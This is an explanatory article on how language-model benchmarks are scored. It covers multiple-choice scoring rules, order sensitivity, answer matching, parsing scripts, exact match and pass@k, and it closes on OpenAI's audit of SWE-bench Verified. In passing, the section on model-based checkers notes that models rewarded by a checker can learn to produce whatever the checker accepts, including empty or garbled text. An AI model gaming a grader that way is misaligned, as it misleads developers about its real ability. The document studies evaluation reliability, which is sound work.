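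Bean and colleagues are more concerned with what researchers claim on the basis of a score. They ask for evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability in question, which 53.4 per cent of the articles offered. They do not ask everyone to abandon exact matching, and they acknowledge that free text is harder and more expensive to evaluate. They consider GSM8K, for example, a generally valid test of school mathematics, although leaked questions have probably raised scores over time. They doubt that the same results are evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and an exact-match score does not show which of these a model lacked when it got an answer wrong.

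## Multiple choice: turning a generated answer into a choice among options

A multiple-choice item gives the model a question, one correct answer and several wrong ones, called distractors. The model only has to pick the one member of A_Q (the set of correct answers) that the examiner has listed, rather than produce a member itself. A program can then compare its choice with the key. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a popular program for running benchmarks, describe multiple choice in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) as a way to avoid the problem of paraphrase, since the best automatic tools for recognising that two answers mean the same thing are the models under evaluation.

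According to Chandak and colleagues, Frederick Kelly introduced the multiple-choice format in 1916 as a quick alternative to grading essays, and later warned that tests using it reduce learning to a search for shortcuts.

### Letters, letter probabilities and option texts

A language model produces text and probabilities, so the evaluator needs a rule for turning these into a choice. The most direct rule is to show the model the question and the lettered options, let it write an answer, and find the letter in what it wrote.

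Letter-probability scoring uses the same prompt but generates no text. The evaluator looks up the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

Option-text scoring, which researchers also call cloze scoring, leaves the options out of the prompt. The evaluator gives the model only the question and calculates how probable the full text of each option would be as a continuation. If option a consists of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and x is the prompt, then

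log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so this rule favours short options. Biderman and colleagues describe two kinds of correction. One divides the log probability by the option's length in tokens or bytes. The other adjusts for phrases that are likely in any context by subtracting log P(a), the option's log probability without the question (after "Answer:" alone, for instance).

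These rules can give different results for the same model and item. Suppose the question is "Why does the sky look blue?" and the correct option is B. The probabilities here are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| | A. Dust | B. Air scatters blue light most | C. It reflects the sea | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | A |
| Probability of the option text | 0.02 | 0.00032 | 0.0081 | A |
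| Average probability per token | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 | C |
| Probability of the text without the question | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | (not used alone) |
| Text probability with the question / without it | 20 | 320 | 81 | B |

The average per token is a geometric mean, so option B's is the fifth root of 0.00032. The three letters have a combined probability of only 0.30. Most of the remaining 0.70 might belong to "The", and the model might go on to write "The answer is B". The model would then be scored as right under two rules, the written answer and the correction for prior probability, and wrong under the other three.

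Option-text scoring also brings back part of the problem that multiple choice was meant to avoid. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) points out that different correct answers compete for probability, although only one of them is on the list. A model that gives a high probability to "Rayleigh scattering" may give little to option B, which means much the same thing. The prior correction is meant to compensate for this. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) similarly notes that two phrasings of one answer can get different scores, because scores are calculated over specific tokens.

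### How much the scoring rule matters

The scoring method can change accuracy substantially. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared letter scoring with length-corrected option-text scoring on 22 models and eight benchmarks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, average accuracy was 63.6 per cent with letters and 40.1 per cent with option texts. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, average accuracy was 34.4 per cent with letters and 70.8 per cent with option texts.

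Both results make sense. Many exam questions begin "Which of the following", which is hard to answer without seeing the options. Continuing a scene is close to what language models learn in training, and turning it into a choice of letters adds a step. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps, but even ten examples often did not close them.

Lee and colleagues propose training a small classifier to choose the format for each item, based on which format suits other models. This raised accuracy, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the new scores are more valid. The classifier also receives the position of the correct answer, which an evaluator may not want to use when deciding how to test a model.

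The choice of rule can also change how models compare. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0 per cent with option texts but 26.6 per cent with letters, which is close to guessing. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7 per cent with option texts and 81.3 per cent with letters. Its lead over GPT-NeoX-20B was therefore 19 points with option texts and 55 with letters. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) also found that results depended on the scoring method.

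Small models may not have learned to connect a letter with an option. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, each with two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They looked for scoring methods that produce scores that rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. Option-text scoring did best for these small models, while lettered options became more informative at seven billion parameters or more.

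In one of their examples, two evaluation setups ranked six Norwegian models and disagreed about the order of 12 of the 15 pairs. This gives a Kendall's τ of −0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly reversed ones. The setups differed in length correction, metric and averaging as well as format, so format alone does not explain the disagreement. The six models differed only in their training data, so a developer who used such a test to choose data for a larger model could have picked the best or the worst set depending on the setup.

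### The first token and the written answer

Letter-probability scoring assumes that the most probable letter matches the answer the model would write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on six chat models. On MMLU, the two answers differed on 9.0 to 51.4 per cent of questions. The highest figure was for Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy was 34.9 per cent when scored by first token and 41.0 per cent when scored by written answer. On questions about public opinion, where models often decline to answer, the mismatch reached 66.2 per cent.

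In *Look at the Text* (2024), one Gemma model had an even larger gap, from 30.2 per cent by first token to 50.8 per cent by written answer.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons why scoring only the first token can misjudge a model's answer. A chat model often starts with a word such as "Sure", so the evaluator compares the probabilities of letters that the model was unlikely to write at that point. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the most probable first token was an option letter for only 9.5 per cent of questions. The first token can also be an option letter used as an ordinary word. If a model writes "A possible answer could be C", first-token scoring may record its answer as A.

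One remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "my answer is:", so that the next token is likely to be an option letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5 to 99.3 per cent. It also raised the model's MMLU accuracy, scored in the usual way by the probabilities of the option letters, from 63.1 to 68.4 per cent.

Reading the written answer avoids both causes, but requires extracting the choice from the text. Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching classified only 55 per cent of replies to the opinion questions correctly, compared with 99 per cent for a language model they had trained for the purpose. Biderman and colleagues note that many providers give outsiders little or no access to token probabilities, so the written answer is the only option for many commercial models. First-token scoring is also a poor fit for models that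 reason at length before answering, because the first token comes before the reasoning.

### The order of the options

Language models can change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered, whereas a person who knows the capital of Canada will choose Ottawa whether it is option A or option D. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each option appeared in every position. Their flip rate is the share of questions for which a model didn't choose the same option in every rotation.

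| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Flip rate on MMLU | Flip rate on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 30.0% |

These are small or inexpensive models, and the strongest current ones may flip less often. Flips were rarer on ARC, where all four models also scored higher.

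A single accuracy figure doesn't show this instability. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) therefore separates average accuracy over all orders from worst-case accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every order. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every order, 30 right in half the orders and 10 always wrong. Its average accuracy is 0.75 and its worst-case accuracy is 0.60. Four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so evaluators usually test only a sample of them. Worst-case accuracy on a sample is at least as high as the true figure, because an untested order might produce another error.

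Order sensitivity grows with the number of options. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8 per cent of Qwen3 8B's answers and 11.0 per cent of Gemma 4 12B's. When the researchers left the plausible candidates in place and shuffled only the options that the model had practically ruled out, 15.3 and 6.0 per cent of the answers still changed. A preference for certain letters or positions would not explain these changes, and rotating the correct answer evenly through the positions can't remove them.

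Hanna and Feng also measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the position of the correct answer, using the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, the standard deviation fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the flip rate fell only from 54.7 to 53.3 per cent. A test for position bias alone would have missed that more than half of the model's answers still depended on the order of the options.

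One remedy is to take a majority vote over the rotations, which requires four runs for a four-option question. Another is to have the model rate each option separately, so that order can't matter. Hanna and Feng found that this often produced ties, and that for 21 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU answers, tie-breaking decided whether the answer counted as correct. Rating options separately also works badly for options such as "all of the above", which mean nothing without the other options.

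### Answering without the question

If a model can find the correct option without reading the question, its score is weak evidence that it could have answered the question. To measure how often this is possible, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test items and tested it on the other half.

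The last column of this table shows scores corrected for guessing with a formula that Qian and colleagues describe, (score − chance) / (1 − chance). The corrected score is 0 for chance-level performance and 1 for a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
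| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |

Some cues are easy to see. In a chemistry question from MMLU-Pro, nine of the ten options are numbers followed by the unit J/K, and the correct one is "0" with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is much longer than the others and lists more parts of a cell.

Attempts to make benchmarks harder have sometimes made this worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. This lowered the score expected from guessing but made the correct answers easier to tell apart from the rest. GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, was meant to be less open to shortcuts. Models that see only its options do score lower when simply prompted, but the trained classifier scored 93 per cent on it, compared with 87 per cent on HellaSwag.

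These results are better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models tested on them. A classifier trained to find cues will find more of them than a model given the question. Without such training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues accept that a model doesn't necessarily use shortcuts when it can also read the question.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) suggests that shortcuts explain only part of models' success. It tested 12 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, reasoning improved accuracy in 27 when the model saw the full item, but in only 15 when it saw just the options. If reasoning mainly helped models exploit the options, we would expect the two counts to be closer.

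*BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice items, reports that models were much more accurate on items they could also solve from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on items the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts. Some items may be solvable without the question because they are easy or because a knowledgeable reader can guess the question, so removing all such items could remove good ones too.

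### Answer matching and Scott's π

Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the options, so the model receives only the question and writes a free answer. A second language model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response means the same as the reference. A judge must decide whether the response is correct without a reference answer.

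The matcher's instructions require a response to contain at least as much information as the reference answer, so the response "Labrador" would match the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers must agree to within 1 per cent.

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues needed a measure of how well each agrees with the truth. The simple percentage of agreement has the same weakness as accuracy: if 70 per cent of responses are correct, a grader that marks everything correct scores 70 per cent. They use Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

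π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. If the grader marks a share p correct and the true share is q, their average is m = (p + q) / 2, and the chance agreement is P_e = m² + (1 − m)². For the grader that marks everything correct, m is 0.85, P_e is 0.745 and π is (0.70 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about −0.18. A grader that marks 70 per cent correct, matching the true share, and agrees with the truth on 90 per cent of responses has a π of 0.76. Chandak and colleagues prefer π to the better-known Cohen's κ because, at the same observed agreement, κ is higher for a grader whose share of "correct" verdicts is further from the true share.

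The first comparison tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program can check the final answers, which provides a ground truth, and the questions also have a multiple-choice version.

| Method | Scott's π with the ground truth |
|---|---|
| Option-text scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
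| DeepSeek V3 as judge | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

In about 85 per cent of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model chose the correct option but gave a wrong free answer. Judging each option separately produced an overall accuracy of about 50 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. Two methods can produce similar accuracy figures while marking different questions as correct.

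The 0.26 for multiple choice means that choosing the right option is weak evidence, item by item, that the model will produce the right answer itself. It doesn't mean that the answer key is unreliable. A judge and a matcher both grade the free response being evaluated, but multiple choice grades a different answer to a different prompt, and even two free-text answers from the same model won't always agree.

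### The human grading

Chandak and colleagues graded responses by hand for two exams with answers in ordinary language, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. From the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, they used DeepSeek V3 to select about 5,500 that seemed answerable without options, then drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects. Each of four models answered 200 of the 800. All four models answered all 198 of GPQA-Diamond's difficult science questions, giving 792 responses.

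Two of the researchers independently compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators where needed. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. Both found 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions suitable, and the final comparison included only these.

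The better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges did worse, and multiple choice generally did worse still. More than 80 per cent of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong responses.

The test somewhat favours matchers because the human graders also compared responses with the reference answer. If a reference answer was wrong, the graders and matchers would tend to make the same mistake, and a judge that marked the response correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the graders.

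### Rankings and costs

Users of a test often want to know how models rank, and Chandak and colleagues found that removing the answer options changed the order of some of the 17 models they compared. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Several commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned these models for conversation.

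Without the options, accuracy on the suitable questions from GPQA-Diamond also dropped by more than 20 per cent across models. The study's best models, from the first half of 2025, scored 60 per cent. Newer models will do better, but the drop suggests that when a multiple-choice benchmark looks nearly solved, its questions can still be useful with the options removed.

Answer matching needs a second model, but with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher it cost no more than multiple choice, and with Llama 4 Scout it cost less. Most of the expense comes from the text that the tested model writes, and models wrote more when they saw options. They often solved the problem first, then compared their result with each option and sometimes started again. On the chemistry question with the bare "0", Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose the nearest, 3.2 J/K.

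A later study found the same kind of drop but no change in order. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC news in six languages. The main test gave five options per question. To check the effect of the format, the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without options, producing 850 pairs of answers. Three language models graded the free answers against the reference answers.

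Accuracy was 86.9 per cent with options and between 70.2 and 71.1 per cent without them, depending on the grader. All three graders put the six chatbots in the same order, and it was the same order as with multiple choice. The format did affect the distances between them, since GPT-4o mini lost about 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 11. Multiple choice therefore made the weakest system look closer to the stronger ones than it was. (Gemini 3 Pro's figure comes from only 100 of the 150 questions.)

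Differences in what the two studies tested help reconcile their results. Six chatbots form 15 pairs whose order could change, while 17 models form 136. The chatbots also differed widely in ability, with accuracies from 69 to 96 per cent in the main test. Every news question asked for a specific fact, such as a date or a figure, that the chatbots could look up. Multiple choice may be good enough to rank systems that differ this much on questions of this kind. It is riskier for ranking closely matched models or for estimating how often a system will be right without being given options.

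### The case for multiple choice, and the limits of matching

The main advantage of multiple choice is that anyone with the answer key can repeat the grading and get the same result. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can find inconsistencies in scientific papers, uses the format for this reason. In its trial of open answers from eight models, different judges gave the same responses different scores and ranked the models differently. Multiple choice also lets test-makers control difficulty through the distractors, and it doesn't depend on a commercial judge model that the provider may change or withdraw.

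Multiple choice makes the grading consistent more than the result as a whole. An answer key always marks "C" the same way, but Hanna and Feng's rotations show that the model might have chosen another answer if the options had been in a different order. Graders of free text can also be consistent when they have a reference answer and the answers are short. Suzgun and colleagues' three graders all agreed on 94.7 per cent of the responses.

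Confident explanations, flattery and vague wording also have no effect on scoring with an answer key, though any of them might influence a language model acting as a judge (the biases of judges are discussed later). Chandak and colleagues found no sign that matchers favoured their own responses, and changing the matcher made little difference to the rankings. But they didn't test responses designed to fool the matcher. Their instructions allow a response to contain other correct answers besides the reference, so a model could list several candidates in case one matches. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

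Biderman and colleagues also see probability-based scoring as useful for comparing models early in training. A model that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions may write poor answers even when it assigns a high probability to the right one, so developers would learn little from its free text.

The most serious limit of answer matching is that it excludes many questions. For MMLU-Pro, the automatic filter kept about 46 per cent of the questions, and the two human graders then kept 62 per cent of their sample. If that sample was typical, fewer than three in ten of the original questions were suitable. Questions in law, psychology and history were removed much more often than those with numerical answers, so science and engineering make up more of the remaining test. Because a model's score may change partly due to this shift in subjects, comparisons between the two formats should use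 the same questions, as the comparison on GPQA-Diamond did.

Chandak and colleagues would rather people write new questions for free-form answers than better distractors for old questions. They point to SimpleQA, whose makers asked for questions with one short, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and they suggest listing several reference answers where a question has more than one. They don't recommend answer matching for translations, summaries, proofs or computer programs.

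## Checking a free answer against a reference or a test

Most benchmarks with short free answers use a program with fixed rules to grade them. The program converts each answer to a 0 or a 1 in several steps. Suppose the question is "A bakery sells 1,250 loaves a week at €2 each. What are its weekly takings in euros?" and the reference answer is "2500". The prompt includes an instruction to finish with "Final answer:" and the result.

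| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Generation | "The bakery takes 1,250 × €2 a week. Final answer: €2,500.00." |
| Extraction by a parsing script | "€2,500.00." |
| Clean-up (currency sign, comma and final full stop removed) | "2500.00" |
| Comparison with "2500" as text | Different, score 0 |
| Comparison with "2500" as a number | Equal, score 1 |

The answer is right, but one of two reasonable comparison rules scores it 0. If the model had left out "Final answer:", a strict script would have found nothing to compare, and both rules would have scored it 0.

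### Exact and quasi-exact match

HELM, a large suite of benchmarks with shared scoring rules, defines two versions of this comparison. Exact match requires the generated text and the reference answer to be identical strings. Quasi-exact match compares them after light processing, such as lowercasing and removing whitespace, punctuation and articles. "The Nile." therefore matches "nile" under quasi-exact match but not under exact match. HELM uses exact match by default for MMLU and quasi-exact match for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Papers often call both "exact match".

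Clean-up removes differences that rarely matter in ordinary words but can matter in numbers and names. A rule that deletes all punctuation turns −5 into 5 and 1/2 into 12, and one that deletes articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so a wrong answer may match the reference. For the competition problems in MATH, HELM instead requires mathematical equivalence, which needs a more complex program to check.

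### Finding the answer in the text

A parsing script usually relies on a regular expression, a pattern that picks out, for example, whatever follows "Final answer:". In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much such scripts and the comparison that follows them distort scores. They ran 36 openly available models on 15 tasks, always asking the models to end their responses in this format. They compared the rule-based grades with grades from a large language model that was given the reference answers. Eleven people labelled a sample of the responses, and their labels matched that model's grades 97.5 per cent of the time.

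Llama 3 70B got the format wrong on more than 60 per cent of the mathematics questions. Its measured accuracy on these questions was 30.4 points too low, and parsing failures accounted for 29.0 of those points. Gemma 3 27B almost always followed the format when answering from a passage, but its score was still 28.7 points too low because the comparison step often rejects answers that are wordier than the reference.

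Even multiple-choice scores were affected. Qwen3 32B lost 23.8 points and fell 18 places in the ranking of 36 models, while Gemma 3 4B rose six places although the script measured its accuracy almost correctly. Few people read a mathematics score as a measure of how well a model follows a format, though that is a useful skill.

Scripts written to read answers in English can fail in other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a script, used with a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops any trailing zeros after it. In German, the bakery's takings of 2,500 euros are written as 2.500, which such a script would read as 2.5.

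More careful scripts try several patterns in turn. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that, in a manual check of 500 responses, such a script had an extraction success rate of 98.7 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent. The study's accuracy figures exclude responses that the script couldn't parse. This hardly matters with so few failures, but if a model broke the format 60 per cent of the time, its accuracy would describe only the other 40 per cent of its answers.

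Laskar and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores from scripts alone were off by more than 10 per cent in many tasks. The scripts were reliable on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, but not on SQuAD v2, so a script that works on one benchmark needs checking on each new one. They recommend using the script for the clear cases and having a person resolve the rest.

They also found that most studies, including model developers' technical reports, don't publish their parsing scripts. A reader who sees two accuracy figures for MATH therefore often can't tell whether the models or the scripts account for the difference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty answer checkers, reports that the extraction method alone can move a MATH score by up to 10 points. Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to report their extraction rules along with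 their prompts and code. They also mention that extraction can be made more reliable by restricting the tokens a model can choose from, so that its output has to fit the format.

### Comparing the answer with the reference

After the script finds the answer, the comparison can still reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The verdicts in this table are typical of simple rules, though a better checker would get some of these cases right.

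| Reference answer | Model's answer | Correct? | Score | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | myocardial infarction | Yes | 0 | Different wording |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Yes | 0 | Different unit |
| 90° | 0.5π | Yes | 0 | Different notation |
| 1969 | July 1969 | Yes | 0 | More detail |
| −5 | 5 | No | 1 | Clean-up deleted the minus sign |
| 20000 | 20001 | No | 1 | Rule allows small numerical errors |

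The last row is based on a real fault. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerates a small relative error.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics convert between notations and test whether two expressions are equal, rather than just comparing strings. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on responses to problems from four datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth, after checking 1,000 of them against human judgements. All three checkers had a precision above 99 per cent, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly right. But their average recall was only 86 per cent, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Recall fell to 78 per cent on the most difficult dataset and below 60 per cent on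 general science questions.

Recall was also lower for stronger models, apparently because they solve problems whose answers are harder to check. A weaker model can therefore score higher than a stronger one. Suppose the weaker model is right 80 per cent of the time and the checker recognises 98 per cent of its correct answers, while the stronger model is right 84 per cent of the time and the checker recognises 92 per cent. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the weaker model scores 78.4 per cent and the stronger one 77.3 per cent.

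*TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5 per cent of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The checker most often rejected correct answers because of differences in language, formatting and notation. This figure is compatible with a recall of 86 per cent because it is a share of rejected responses, whereas recall is a share of correct ones. For example, if 82 per cent of responses are correct and a checker rejects 14 per cent of those along with every wrong answer, about 39 per cent of its rejections are mistakes.

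A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8 per cent of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2 per cent. A paper that names its checker but not the settings therefore omits important information.

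### Checkers that are models themselves

A language model can recognise many equivalent answers that no one has written a rule for, but models differ greatly in how well they do this. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues' matchers, however, agreed almost perfectly with the ground truth on the hardest MATH questions, so the error rate of one model-based checker does not reliably predict that of another.

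Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by running the rules first and asking a language model only about the answers the rules rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98 per cent.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a much smaller model, an encoder with 210 million parameters, and trained it on about a million labelled examples to predict whether an answer agrees with the reference. This table shows how often each method gave the same label as the large model that labelled the data.

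| Benchmark | Parsing script and rules | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 67.0% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 93.7% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 91.6% | 92.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the same model labelled both the encoder's training data and the test data. The human check suggests that this advantage is small.

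In the same study, BLEURT, an older neural metric of text similarity, correctly judged 80 per cent of the answers to AIME 2024 but only 18 per cent of those to ASDiv, a set of easy word problems. A checker that rejected every answer would produce this pattern, because models get most AIME problems wrong and most ASDiv problems right.

Some model-based checkers also accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi mention language models that approved a response consisting only of a colon. Huang and colleagues found that empty characters and garbled text could fool checkers that write out their reasoning, while checkers that only return a verdict were harder to fool. An ordinary test will contain few such answers, but developers also use checkers to reward models during training, where a model can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts.

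### Long answers and sudden jumps

Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, and this affects long answers most. Suppose the only accepted answer has L tokens, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer matches is then p^L.

| Probability of getting each token right | 1 token | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
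|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 4 points to the score on one-token answers and 53 points on 50-token answers. A reader who saw only the second result could think the model had suddenly learned the task.

Researchers have reported many such jumps. They call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger models have it, especially when it appears abruptly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the metric creates many of these jumps. On their account, the chance of getting each token right rises gradually as models grow, but exact match makes the improvement look sudden.

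"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability as models grow can come from the choice of metric. On arithmetic, improvement with size in the GPT-3 family looked much smoother when accuracy was replaced with edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer. Small test sets also hide weak abilities. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each token right, for example, it gets about one 50-token answer in 200 right, so it has roughly a 60 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score. Harsh enough metrics also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks.

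Jason Wei, whose 2022 paper with colleagues popularised the term, replied that for many tasks people only care whether the whole answer is right. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so the jump in exact match is real for the person making the call. This seems correct, but it is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' main point, because a model's usefulness can change suddenly without a sudden change in what it has learned.

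Another objection is that the formula treats tokens as independent. An early mistake in a calculation often spoils everything after it, and sometimes one difficult token decides the whole answer. The formula also can't explain a jump in scores when the answer is a single letter. A related effect can still make a multiple-choice score jump, since the model's choice changes as soon as the correct option becomes slightly more probable than the best wrong one.

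Later results support both sides to some extent. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predicted text in training rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then improved, even under metrics that give partial credit. So the metric does not explain every jump. In the same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast from a model's size partly because it depends on the probabilities of the particular wrong options. A jump under exact match is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model unless a more gradual metric shows it too. (Partial credit by word overlap has problems of its own, which are the subject of the next section.)

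Assuming that only one string is correct is reasonable for a long number, but even a perfect 50-token explanation will almost never match the reference exactly.

### Testing programs by running them

Exact match would fail in the same way for computer programs, but evaluators can run a program instead. A unit test gives the program an input and checks its output, which is another way to decide whether a response belongs to A_Q, the set of correct answers.

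The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs written by a model passes all the tests. Evaluators estimate it by generating n programs for each problem, counting the number c that pass, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that a random selection of k programs contains only failures. If 3 of 10 programs pass, then

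- pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30
- pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 = 0.92.

The simpler calculation 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83, which is too low because it allows the same failed program to come up more than once among the five.

The pass@1 of 0.30 and the pass@5 of 0.92 describe the same ten programs. Pass@5 is relevant to someone who can test five programs and keep one that works, while pass@1 is relevant to someone who receives only one program.

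Tests check only the cases somebody thought to include. Gupta and Joshi report that pass@k fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Weak tests matter more as k grows. If a model never solves a problem but the tests wrongly accept 5 per cent of its programs, its pass@1 is 0.05 and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

Mathematical proofs allow an even stricter check. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Gupta and Joshi point out that this guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem.

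### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python software projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch must pass a set of hidden tests, which check that it solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Some of the original tests were faulty, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and in 2024 released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

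In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems.

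The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that names the function differently fails. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for things the description didn't ask for. In one case the original human fix dealt with three issues, but the description given to the model covered only one.

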